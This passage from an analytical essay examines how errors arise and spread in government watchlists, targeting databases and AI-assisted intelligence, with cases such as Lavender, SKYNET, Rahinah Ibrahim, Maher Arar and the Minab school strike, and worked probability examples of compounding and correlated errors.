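A more serious doubt concerns what the checkers counted as correct. They reportedly tested for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, so a police officer or clerk might have passed without being a fighter. The Guardian reports that American and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at about 25,000 to 30,000 people. If 90% of the 37,000 people on the list were militants, it held 33,300 of them, more than the whole of that wing. If the list had included all 30,000 and nobody else who qualified, its precision would have been 81%. With 25,000,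 it would have been 68%. Members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group that Lavender also covered, would raise these figures, as would new recruits. But to reach 90%, the program would still have had to find nearly every fighter in Gaza, which is hard to believe because the army needed it to identify junior fighters it did not already know. It is more likely that the checkers used a broad definition.

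The sample would also have missed some cases of mistaken identity. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when an operative had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger. A checker who asked only whether the phone's registered owner belonged to Hamas would mark such a case as correct, although the army would then follow the phone to another man's house. To strike the right person, the army must be right both that the listed person is a militant and that he still has the phone, and each judgment has its own error rate. If 90% of the names were militants, 90% of the phones were still with their owners, and the two kinds of error were independent, only 81% of the strikes would be aimed at a listed militant.

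Nobody outside the military can now measure these rates. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the claims can't be fully assessed without access to the systems. It also finds no sign that the army used the results of its strikes to correct the systems.

### SKYNET and the search for couriers

The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications for the United States, wanted to use an earlier program, SKYNET, to find al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan from phone records. These records show who called whom, when and from where. A courier might travel overnight, swap SIM cards often and mostly receive calls. According to internal NSA slides that The Intercept published in 2015, at a cut-off that missed 50% of known couriers, the program wrongly flagged 0.008% of other people.

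A false positive rate of 0.008% is more than a thousand times lower than 10%, but at that rate the program would still wrongly flag about 4,400 of the roughly 55 million phone users whose records the slides referred to. Even if Pakistan had 1,000 couriers and the program found 500 of them, only about 10% of the people it flagged would be couriers.

In *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (Ars Technica, 2016), Grothoff and Porup argued against the program. They noted that the NSA had only seven known couriers to learn from, which it compared with a random sample of 100,000 phone users. Patrick Ball, a statistician who works on human rights, told them that seven was far too few and that the agency's way of testing the model was unsound. The headline rate of 0.008% amounts to eight people in a sample of 100,000, so with slightly different luck the estimate for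 the whole country could have been 2,000 or 8,000.

The slides showed a high score for Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, and labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. A reporter who interviews militants travels to the same places as a courier and talks to some of the same people, so these patterns can indicate reporting instead of courier work.

The title's suggestion of thousands of deaths goes well beyond the evidence. Robbins replied in the Guardian (*Has a rampaging AI algorithm really killed thousands in Pakistan?*, 2016) that the slides described a way to produce leads for analysts, and that nothing in them showed the agency passing its results to drone operators. He seems to be right about the slides. An agency hunting for al-Qaeda's leaders also has a good reason to follow a courier instead of killing him. A list on which one name in ten is a courier would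 be an excellent start for investigators, who can drop the other nine after a closer look, but it would be indefensible as a target list. Because the slides do not establish how the agency used the results, the figure of 4,400 people is an estimate of false leads, not of victims.

### Xinjiang's platform for flagging people

In Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live, police have used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to flag people for investigation or detention. It combines data from checkpoints, phones and official files. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies*, it also uses databases unrelated to policing, such as records of second-hand cars.

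In November 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published four of the platform's internal bulletins from June 2017, along with other leaked documents, as the *China Cables*. One bulletin covers a single week in southern Xinjiang, in which the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to what the bulletin calls education and training, meaning the internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. By the time officials wrote the bulletin, they had detained about two-thirds of the people flagged. The Chinese embassy in London called the documents fabricated, and the government has described the camps as vocational training centres.

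Another bulletin concerns Zapya, an app for sharing files between phones without an internet connection. The platform had identified more than 1.8 million Uyghur users of the app. Under the bulletin, officials were to investigate 40,557 of them one by one and send anyone they could not clear of suspicion for "concentrated training", a form of detention. Such a rule makes officials more likely to detain people they know little about.

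An error rate for the IJOP is hard to define. The police could check whether a woman used Zapya, and the platform was probably right about such facts for most people. But using an app is not extremism, and the bulletins give no definition of an untrustworthy person to check the results against. Human Rights Watch had found the same vagueness when it examined the police's IJOP app for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The app directed officers' attention to people who used too much electricity or avoided their neighbours. Better data would make such a system more consistent without making its judgements more correct.

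### Students with a hit in a crime database

An agency can make the same mistake without any scoring model, by treating a database hit as a conclusion about the person. In spring 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database that police use to look up warrants and criminal histories. Officials testified in court that the search produced about 6,400 hits. ICE then terminated thousands of students' records in the system that the government and universities use to track who is studying lawfully. The American Immigration Lawyers Association counted more than 4,700 terminations.

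A hit could mean that police had once stopped or arrested a student, or that a prosecutor had brought a charge and dropped it. Under the immigration rules, a student loses status for criminal activity only after a conviction for a violent crime that carries a possible sentence of more than a year. The search alone could not show whether a student had such a conviction. Akshar Patel, one of the students who sued, had faced a reckless driving charge that a court later dismissed. His name was on a spreadsheet with hundreds of others, and an official replied within a day with an instruction to terminate them all.

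In these cases the database may have been entirely accurate and the right student identified. The error was to check whether the person appeared in a police database, which is easy, instead of answering the legal question. Students filed more than a hundred lawsuits, and judges in many of them ordered ICE to restore the records. On 25 April 2025, government lawyers announced that ICE would reactivate the terminated records while it wrote a new policy. The students remained at risk because the new policy gave ICE wider grounds for terminating records, including the revocation of a student's visa.

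### Checking voters' citizenship

States have made a related mistake with SAVE, a federal service that government offices originally used to check immigrants' eligibility for benefits. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security connected SAVE to Social Security data and let states upload whole voter lists. States wanted to find registered voters who were not citizens, since only citizens may vote in federal elections.

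A citizen can be flagged as a noncitizen because of an outdated record. Someone who got a Social Security number as an immigrant and later naturalised may still be listed as a foreigner in the Social Security file because nobody updated it. Citizenship is especially hard to verify for people who gained it as children when their parents naturalised, since many never applied for their own certificate of citizenship.

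Non-citizens on the voter rolls are also rare, so even a small rate of stale records matters. Suppose a state has a million naturalised voters and 1,000 registered non-citizens. If SAVE flags every non-citizen but also one naturalised voter in 500, two-thirds of its 3,000 flags will be wrong.

In October 2025, Texas announced that SAVE had identified 2,724 "potential noncitizens" among its more than 18 million registered voters, and sent the names to counties for investigation. Officials in Travis County, which includes Austin, found that about a quarter of those flagged there had shown proof of citizenship when they registered through the state's driving-licence agency, so the state already had that evidence when it sent out the names. ProPublica and the Texas Tribune reported in February 2026 that Homeland Security had corrected results it had given to at least five states after SAVE misidentified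 citizens.

Most of the flagged Texans may still have been non-citizens, and a flag that leads an official to look up a passport does little harm. But Texas counties send flagged voters a letter asking for proof of citizenship, and cancel their registration if no proof arrives within 30 days. A county can therefore remove a citizen who has moved or thrown the letter away, just as it removes a non-citizen who has no proof to send.

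## How errors spread and add up between stages

An outdated Social Security record can lead a Texas county to cancel a naturalised citizen's voter registration if SAVE and the state pass on the error and the county acts on it, even if none of them makes a new mistake.

The harm a multi-stage system does depends on how its stages are connected. Adding a stage can multiply the errors, leave them unchanged or remove most of them.

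### Stages in a row

Suppose each stage handles a case correctly 95% of the time, mistakes are independent, and a mistake at any stage makes the final result wrong. With three stages, the final result is right about 86% of the time (0.95³). A name on a list passes through roughly eight stages, which lowers the figure to 66%. For all eight to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 99.4% of the time. An auditor who examined only one stage and found it 95% accurate might be satisfied, even though a third of the final results were wrong.

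The mistakes may not be independent. If all three stages fail on the same 5% of people, such as those with very common surnames, the chain is right for 95% of people, compared with 85% if each stage fails on a different 5%. Correlated errors therefore harm fewer people in this example, but the same people suffer at every stage, and each record about them may seem to confirm the one before.

### Checks that fail together

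Correlation has the opposite effect on checks. An error gets through only if every check misses it, so more errors get through when the checks tend to miss the same ones. Suppose 1,000 wrong names go to two reviewers, each of whom catches 80% of errors. If they miss errors independently, 40 names (4%) get past both. If they miss the same names, 200 (20%) do. The share that gets through is the first reviewer's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the names the first one missed. If the second reviewer misses 60% of those names, 120 remain.

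Two reviewers can easily miss the same errors. Suppose 800 of 1,000 errors are visible in the file, as conflicting birth dates are, and 200 are not. For example, the analyst who mixed up the shipping records of the two men named Tomas Varga may have left a consistent file on the freight broker. Careful reviewers who read only the file will all catch the 800 and miss the 200. Each reviewer catches 80% of the errors, and ten in a row still catch only 80%. If each caught 80% but their misses were independent, ten reviewers would let through about one error in ten million. An agency that tested its reviewers one at a time would get the same score in both cases, so it could not tell whether their misses were independent.

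### When another stage helps

Extra stages can also make a list far more accurate. The screening test in the earlier example flagged 99 people who belonged on the list and 9,999 who did not. If the agency runs a second test on those 10,098 people, with the same error rates but entirely different evidence, it keeps 98 of the first group and 100 of the second, which raises precision from 1% to about 50%. A third such test would keep 97 people who belong on the list and one who does not, for a precision of 99%. Together, the two added tests would wrongly remove two people whom the first test had correctly flagged.

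This works because each test can remove names and uses evidence that the earlier ones lacked. Repeating the first test on the same data would remove nobody. An approval stage would also remove nobody if officials had no time to open the file.

### The same tip counted twice

Agreement between agencies is persuasive when they rely on separate sources, because they are then unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a broker named Varga traffics arms. A port official then reports that he does, and the agency considers such a report 20 times as likely if he is a trafficker as if he isn't. The odds rise from 1 to 999 to 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%. A second, independent report of the same quality would multiply the odds by 20 again and bring the probability to about 29%. But if a second agency merely repeated what the port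 official said, the probability should stay at about 2%.

| Reports received | Probability if all are independent | Probability if all repeat one source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 28.6% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 2.0% |

An analyst who mistakes four copies of one tip for four reports will be almost certain of something that is probably false.

Even a suspicion of copying should greatly reduce a report's weight. Suppose that a second agency, when it investigates for itself, reports 80% of traffickers and 4% of innocent people, which gives the same ratio of 20, but that half the time it repeats the first agency. Once the first agency has accused Varga, the probability that the second will also accuse him is 90% if he is guilty and 52% if he is innocent. Its report therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.7 and raises the probability of guilt to 3.3%, compared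 with 29% if the report were known to be independent. To weigh the second report properly, the analyst has to know its **provenance**, the recorded history of where the information came from and who has since relied on it.

### Corrections that miss a copy

A wrong entry can do harm as long as it remains in one database, so a correction has to reach every database that holds a copy. If an agency sends a deletion to ten databases and each has an independent 95% chance of carrying it out, at least one copy survives about 40% of the time. Even if each has a 99% chance, a copy survives nearly 10% of the time.

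If one of the ten databases keeps a deleted name and later sends its contents to the others as new information, the name returns everywhere, perhaps with a more recent date that makes it look like a new finding. Auditors of the US terrorist watchlist found nearly the reverse error, in which a late deletion erased a newly valid entry. Both errors happen when the message contains only an instruction to "add" or "delete", without the history of the decision behind it.

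### When being stopped becomes evidence

Border officers who stop a listed traveller usually record the encounter. An analyst who later sees five such stops in the file may conclude that the person keeps attracting official attention. But the officers stopped the traveller because he was on the list and would have done so whether or not he was guilty, so the stops are not evidence of guilt or innocence.

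Suppose Varga is on a watchlist because of the port official's tip, with a 2% chance of being a trafficker. If an analyst treats each stop as doubling the odds, five stops raise the probability to about 39%. But the stops may be evidence in his favor. If each includes a search that would find something on 30% of traffickers and on nobody else, an empty search multiplies the odds by 0.7, and five empty searches lower the probability to about 0.3%. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 100, depending on whether the analyst counts the stops or uses what the officers found. The lower estimate assumes the searches are independent, but a trafficker careful enough to pass one would probably pass the others.

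A stop can produce real evidence, such as a forged passport. The danger is greatest when records note the stop but leave out its result.

### Rahinah Ibrahim and the wrong boxes

Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, spent years trying to find out why the US government had put her on the No Fly List. Judge William Alsup, who heard her case in a California federal court in 2013, explained why in his 2014 decision in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*. In November 2004, FBI agent Kevin Kelley had filled in a nomination form the wrong way round. The form told agents to mark the databases in which the person should *not* appear, but Kelley marked the ones he wanted her in, including the milder Selectee List, and left the No Fly List blank. Whoever processed the form followed it correctly and put her on the No Fly List.

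A clearer form might have prevented the mistake, and so might a confirmation sent back to Kelley that read, "You have asked us to bar this person from flying."

In January 2005 Ibrahim, who was recovering from surgery and needed a wheelchair, went to San Francisco airport to fly home. Police handcuffed her in front of her teenage daughter and held her for about two hours. Officials then took her off the No Fly List, and she flew the next day. Her removal was the best opportunity to find the error, because whoever decided on it could have asked the agent why he had put her on the list, but nobody seems to have done so.

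Less than a month later, the State Department revoked her student visa. In an email included in the trial evidence, a visa official wrote that a stack of similar cases contained almost no information against the people concerned. He explained that asking each FBI agent for the reasons would take too long, so the office would accept the existence of an investigation as an initial sign that the person might be ineligible. The office did this even though such an investigation was opened to find out whether the person was dangerous.

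Her name came off the main watchlist in September 2006, went back on in March 2007 and came off again that May. The trial record doesn't show why her name returned or whether every agency that received copies removed it. In 2009 officials listed her again, under an exception to the normal reasonable-suspicion standard. Kelley learned of his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in September 2013, almost nine years after he made it.

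The wrong boxes do not explain everything that happened to her. Kelley did intend to put her on some lists, and the government kept its reasons for the later visa refusals secret. But it conceded that she posed no threat, and Alsup thought the timing of her later troubles suspicious. He compared bad information in the government's linked databases to "a bad credit report that will never go away". He ordered the government to trace the mistaken designation through its records and either delete it or add a correction beside it. This deals with surviving copies better than removing a name from one list does.

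### Maher Arar and the borrowed label

In Ibrahim's case one government copied its own mistake, but the Canadian engineer Maher Arar suffered because one government passed a description of him to another. In *Report of the Events Relating to Maher Arar* (2006), Dennis O'Connor, the judge who led Canada's public inquiry into the case, traced how this happened.

Canadian police became interested in Arar after he met one of their suspects at an Ottawa café in October 2001, which was a fair reason to look into him. But when they asked US customs to watch for Arar and his wife, they described the couple as Islamic extremists suspected of links to al-Qaeda, and O'Connor found no basis for the description. A supervisor who asked for the supporting evidence could have stopped the error there.

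In April 2002 the police gave American agencies three compact discs containing their investigation files, without checking the files for accuracy or relevance or attaching the usual restrictions on their use. Some of the information about Arar was wrong. For example, the police had told the Americans that he was near Washington on 11 September 2001, when he was in San Diego.

American officials detained Arar at a New York airport on 26 September 2002. On 4 October the Canadian police told them that they could not link him to al-Qaeda. This corrected the label while he was still in New York, but four days later the United States sent him to Syria, where interrogators tortured him and the authorities held him for almost a year. O'Connor concluded that the American decision very likely relied on the inaccurate Canadian information. He could not be certain because the US government refused to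 take part in the inquiry.

Arar then falsely confessed under torture to having trained in Afghanistan. Syrian officials gave a summary of his statements to the Canadian ambassador, and Canadian officials passed it to the police and the intelligence service without warning them that it was probably the product of torture. Someone who saw only the summary could have mistaken it for independent support for the original suspicion, when that suspicion was largely why Arar was in a Syrian cell.

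O'Connor found no evidence that Arar had committed any offence or threatened Canada's security. The Canadian government apologised in 2007 and paid him C$10.5 million. The United States nevertheless kept him on its watchlist and told Canada that it had information independent of anything Canada had supplied. Stockwell Day, Canada's public safety minister, saw the American material and said it did not change his view. Without knowing where that material came from, nobody outside the two governments can tell whether the Americans had a second source or an altered copy of the Canadian information.

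### Two men and one phone in Takhar

On 2 September 2010, US aircraft attacked a convoy in Takhar province in northern Afghanistan and killed ten men. The US military announced that one of them was Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's deputy shadow governor of the province. Kate Clark, a researcher in Kabul, concluded in *The Takhar Attack* (2011) that this man was really Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had stopped fighting years earlier. He was campaigning for his nephew in a parliamentary election.

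According to Clark's reconstruction, American analysts were following phones they associated with Amin. When the person using one of them called himself Zabet Amanullah, they took the name to be Amin's alias and so combined the records of two men. The officers she interviewed insisted that they had been tracking phones, not names.

The merger also explains why the Americans did not make the most obvious check, which was to ask Afghan officials who Amanullah was. He was well known, and they could have identified him. But an analyst who believes that a name is an alias has no reason to look for a separate person who really has it. Analysts could also dismiss evidence against the merger, such as the man's open travel with an election convoy, as a clever disguise.

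The US military rejected this account. David Petraeus, who commanded the international forces in Afghanistan, told the American programme *Frontline* that there was no question about the man's identity. He cited days of continuous surveillance, which other intelligence had confirmed. But Clark's evidence that Amanullah was a real and separate person is strong. Many people knew him, and the researcher Michael Semple later met the real Muhammad Amin alive in Pakistan.

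Even excellent surveillance of that kind can leave the question unanswered. Suppose analysts are 70% likely to be right that a phone belongs to Amin, and 90% likely to be following the right phone. If the two judgements are independent, the analysts have a 63% chance of following Amin. More days of watching might raise the 90% to almost 100%, but the chance of following Amin would never exceed 70%. Raising it further requires testing the link between the phone and the man with evidence that does not come from the phone.

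### The school at Minab

A list of places can go wrong in the same way as a list of people. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. President Donald Trump initially blamed Iran, but by 11 March The New York Times (2026) had reported a preliminary American finding that the United States was responsible. Officers at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had produced the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

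The target entry appears to have been out of date. The school building had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show the school and the base in one compound in 2013, but separated by a fence in 2016, with a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council later concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile meant for the base, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The US government rejected their report. If the experts are right about the aim, more accurate missiles would not have saved the children, just as better name matching would not help someone an agency had listed by mistake.

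#### The note that went nowhere

An American analyst had noticed the change in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst recorded it in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. A US official similarly told AP that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, but that the discovery was not shared widely enough between agencies. The people who developed targets did not know that the building was a school.

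An automatic message from the analyst's tool to the people who maintain the target database could have stopped the error from spreading, as could any of the later reviews. The weakness was long-standing. The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. The Decoder also reports that some of the target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was already 10 or 20 years old.

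Most accounts mention old imagery, but it may explain less than it seems to. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the images used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, published in September 2026, which found that a satellite image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both reports are accurate, even the old images could have revealed the school to someone who examined them with an open mind. The error may have persisted because reviewers accepted the database label and checked only that the building was still there.

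#### The warnings and the missing checks

The system apparently flagged the problem. In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had been warned that the intelligence behind some targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as quoted in Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026). The commanders added the targets to the strike list anyway. Two of CNN's sources attributed this to "expediency", because a full check would have delayed the target lists at the start of the war. The error would have been stopped at this point by a rule that kept any entry with such a warning off the strike list until a named person had cleared it.

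The story about the warnings can look better supported than it is because several outlets carried it. Consortium News, The New Arab and KEYT, a Californian television station, all repeated CNN, which relied on three anonymous sources. The story of the 2019 note has somewhat broader support. The Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg may have run the same report, since The Decoder mentions that the DIA had replied to questions from Bloomberg. AP's official appears to be a separate source, although the same anonymous official could have spoken to more than one newsroom.

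Other safeguards had also weakened. The Pentagon keeps no-strike lists of protected places such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, a former official in its civilian-protection office, told AP that staff knew the list was out of date and that cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had stopped updates. Bloomberg found that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official had reviewed the Minab site, according to Erfan. A no-strike list can catch errors in the target database because it need not share them, but it fails as a check when both are out of date about the same building.

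US doctrine also includes target vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence behind a proposed target. Vetting is optional, and The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command used it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

Speed made each of these lapses more dangerous. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Suppose one entry in 200 described a place that had since become civilian. A force that struck 50 targets a day would hit such a place about once every four days and could check the rest of its list after the first mistake. A force that struck 1,000 a day would hit about five such places on the first day, before it had time to learn from its mistakes.

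Central Command was also slow to learn from the strike. A standard review, in which intelligence analysts examine everything known about a strike, had not begun by early July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, another account of CNN's reporting. One source said the review could not run at the same time as the ongoing independent investigation. But Central Command also restricted access to what investigators had learned from interviews, which commanders still launching strikes could have used.

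#### What part AI played

The Pentagon had not published its investigation by mid-October 2026, though the report had been almost finished for months. Lawmakers had demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026). The public therefore knows its contents only through officials who described it to reporters.

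Investigators reportedly blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The AI system was Maven, made by Palantir. Defense One (2026) explains that Maven combines open sources with classified ones, such as the DIA's databases, to identify possible targets. It also matches weapons to targets and assesses the damage. Anthropic's language model Claude was part of the system, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder.

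AI did not create the original error. The school opened, and an analyst noted it, years before Maven was used in this war. Just Security reported that in the spring officials also thought an AI-assisted system was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike overstates the findings it describes.

The more plausible criticism is that people relied on Maven to catch old errors. The software cut the time needed to assemble and vet target lists from hours to minutes, and some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it didn't. If Maven took the site's description from the DIA's database, its output could not confirm that description, and an officer who saw the same location in both would have had only one source.

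Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for identifying faults in it, and that nothing showed its software was to blame. After the strike, Palantir added a function to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed. The addition suggests that the check was technically possible, but it does not prove that the earlier version was defective, because companies often add safeguards after accidents they did not cause.

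Nobody has publicly established whether Maven proposed the school as a target, raised its priority or only processed an entry that officers had already chosen. The accounts of the warnings also seem to conflict. CNN's sources described alerts inside the military's target-development platform, while Bloomberg's described staff who expected a warning from Maven and did not get one. Both could be true if the platform and Maven were different systems. Officers might then have ignored the platform's alerts partly because they trusted Maven, but this is speculation. Officials have also not said whether a person verified the target before the strike, a question that Military Times called central to the inquiries.

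### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, a false report written with AI nearly led to an armed operation. Lillis and Cohen revealed the episode for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst reported that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report then circulated across the US military.

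The military prepared to intercept the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board and aircraft already in the air, according to CNN's story, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that the analyst had used AI and the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

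Unlike at Minab, the error here began with the software, but it spread in a familiar way. An intelligence report presented a chatbot's guess about a manifest as a statement, without showing readers that it came from a chatbot. As more units acted on the report, their activity may have made it seem more credible, although none of them had new evidence about the cargo. A colleague who compared the report with the manifest could have stopped the error on the first day. A note that a chatbot had made the identification would have told later readers what to check.

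The final check worked because the officials went back to how the analyst had produced the report. If they had instead asked another unit whether it had heard about the ship, it would probably have said yes. Their success is only partly reassuring, since it came so late. If such last-minute checks catch four false reports in five, one operation still goes ahead on a false report for every four that are stopped. Boarding a ship would at least reveal what was in the hold, whereas a missile strike might destroy the evidence.

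Retellings of the episode disagree about who found the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with discovering that AI had generated the report, but CNN's text says the analyst had written it. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

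## What human reviewers catch and miss

The officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship caught the chatbot's mistake by checking how the analyst had produced the report. Agencies that assemble lists of people also rely on a reviewer to catch mistakes before anyone acts on them. A reviewer can sign off on every name without being equipped to do this, which requires information that the machine did not use, enough time to examine it, the authority to refuse, and some way of learning about past mistakes.

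### Twenty seconds for each name

B., one of the Israeli officers who described Lavender to +972 Magazine, said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, reviewed dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human". According to the interview, as quoted by Common Dreams, officers at first checked whether the program had made a mistake. Later they checked only that the target was a man, which they could tell from his voice. If he was, they had permission to bomb him, subject to an examination of the expected harm to bystanders.

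Officers checked for a man's voice because they assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake and a man was not, as Opinio Juris' *Lavender Unveiled* (2024) points out. A woman's voice on a listed man's phone would show that the wrong person had it, but a man's voice reveals much less. In record linkage, agreement on sex doubles the odds of a match, adding one point of match weight, when the alternative is a random member of the population, which is about half male. It leaves the odds unchanged when the alternative is another man, and by B.'s own account, most of Lavender's mistakes involved another man. The check would also miss a policeman whom the program had mistaken for a fighter.

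Suppose 100 of 1,000 names are wrong, and in ten of those cases a woman has the phone. The review removes those ten and leaves 90 wrong names among 990, so the error rate falls from 10% to 9.1%. Examining collateral damage would not catch the other 90, because it concerns who else might die, not whether the target is the right man.

In its statement, the Israeli military describes a very different process, in which analysts must examine each target independently and every strike requires its own assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm. Elliott notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second review. He also cites two Israeli academics who say that senior intelligence officers and legal advisers examined the software's recommendations afterwards. One of the academics says these reviewers sometimes sent targets back. In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*,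 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite The Washington Post and call the reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous officer, B., describing his own work. Longreads (2024) and many other outlets repeated it, but it is not an average for the army. If B. is truthful, his account is good evidence that some reviews were this short, but only weak evidence of how many were.

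### What a longer review would cost

One officer who spends 20 seconds on each name can review 1,000 names in about five and a half hours, which fits within a shift. If each name took an hour, reviewing 1,000 a day would require 125 officers, each working eight hours without a break.

Careful review is more feasible when a list grows by fewer than the 1,000 names a day used for the second figure. Spending an hour on each of the 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked at its peak would occupy 100 officers for about 46 days. That is a heavy burden in wartime, but not an impossible one for a national army. The main drawback would have been fewer strikes in the first weeks. The Guardian quoted one officer who defended the practice as saying that with a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". Several of the officers said that in earlier wars staff had discussed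 each person before a legal adviser signed off.

Elliott made a similar calculation for the lawyers. Israel's air force said it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott guessed that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty to review them, which would have given each lawyer about 17 minutes per target. The former military lawyer who disputed Elliott's article replied that not every target needs a lawyer's review, and Elliott accepts that the army had probably validated some targets before the war. The former lawyer, who had taken part in thousands of these reviews, also wrote that on several occasions his objections had averted a mistake that would have caused civilian casualties.

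More time helps mainly if the reviewer uses it to gather new evidence. With an hour, an officer could compare the voice on the phone with an older recording of the listed man, or find out why the phone is now at a different address at night. An officer who spent the hour rereading the program's data would probably reach the same conclusion as the program.

### Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and circulated an image of it through Interpol. The FBI searched for a match in a database of millions of prints, and the software returned 20 candidates. After a detailed comparison, an FBI examiner concluded that the print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner and a unit chief agreed, but all three were wrong. The Justice Department's Office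 of the Inspector General investigated the case and reported in 2006.

The print came from an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, who was not in the database. The software looks for the most similar prints it can find, and Mayfield's was extremely close. As many as ten of the points where ridges end or split were arranged in much the same way in both prints. As with names and birth dates, a search of a large enough file will find such look-alikes by coincidence. If one print in ten million resembled the Madrid print this closely, a search of 100 million would turn up about ten.

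After finding the ten points, the examiners began to see further similarities that did not exist. They read details from Mayfield's clear print into murky parts of the Madrid print. They also explained away differences. The upper left part of the Madrid print did not match Mayfield's at all, so they attributed it to a separate touch, possibly by another person.

The inspector general's office did not think that the examiners had put too much faith in the software. The software had offered 20 candidates rather than one, and the first examiner had run at least seven other prints from the Madrid investigation without declaring a match. Examiners need the software because they cannot compare a print with millions of others by hand. But it cannot reliably distinguish the true source from a close look-alike, so the process depends on an examiner who is willing to reject all 20 candidates.

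The second examiner knew that a colleague had already declared a match. Some of the outside experts the FBI later consulted thought this had "tainted" his verification. The inspector general's office was less sure, because an independent expert appointed by the court had also attributed the print to Mayfield and had no reason to defer to an FBI colleague. This argument is weak, because the court's expert was reviewing the FBI's identification and so knew its answer too. Even without pressure to agree, he may have seen what he expected to see. The office did recommend that the FBI adopt blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion.

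Spanish police had meanwhile compared the prints themselves, and the FBI learned on 13 April that their result was negative. Two days later, without having asked the Spanish police for their reasons, the FBI's examiners said they were "absolutely confident". The FBI then sent one of them to Madrid to argue its case. By this time the laboratory knew that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. One examiner admitted that they might have reconsidered if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements.

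The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May the court's expert endorsed the match, and the Spanish police announced the same day that the print was Daoud's. The judge released Mayfield the next day, after two weeks in jail. The Spanish examiners had independently reached a negative result, but they had no authority over the FBI, so it did not prevent the arrest. The court's expert could have persuaded the judge to free Mayfield, but he already knew the FBI's conclusion when he examined the same prints.

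### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should make them doubt it. It can lead someone to act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). The staff who reportedly expected the Maven software to flag outdated intelligence about the school at Minab may have made an error of omission.

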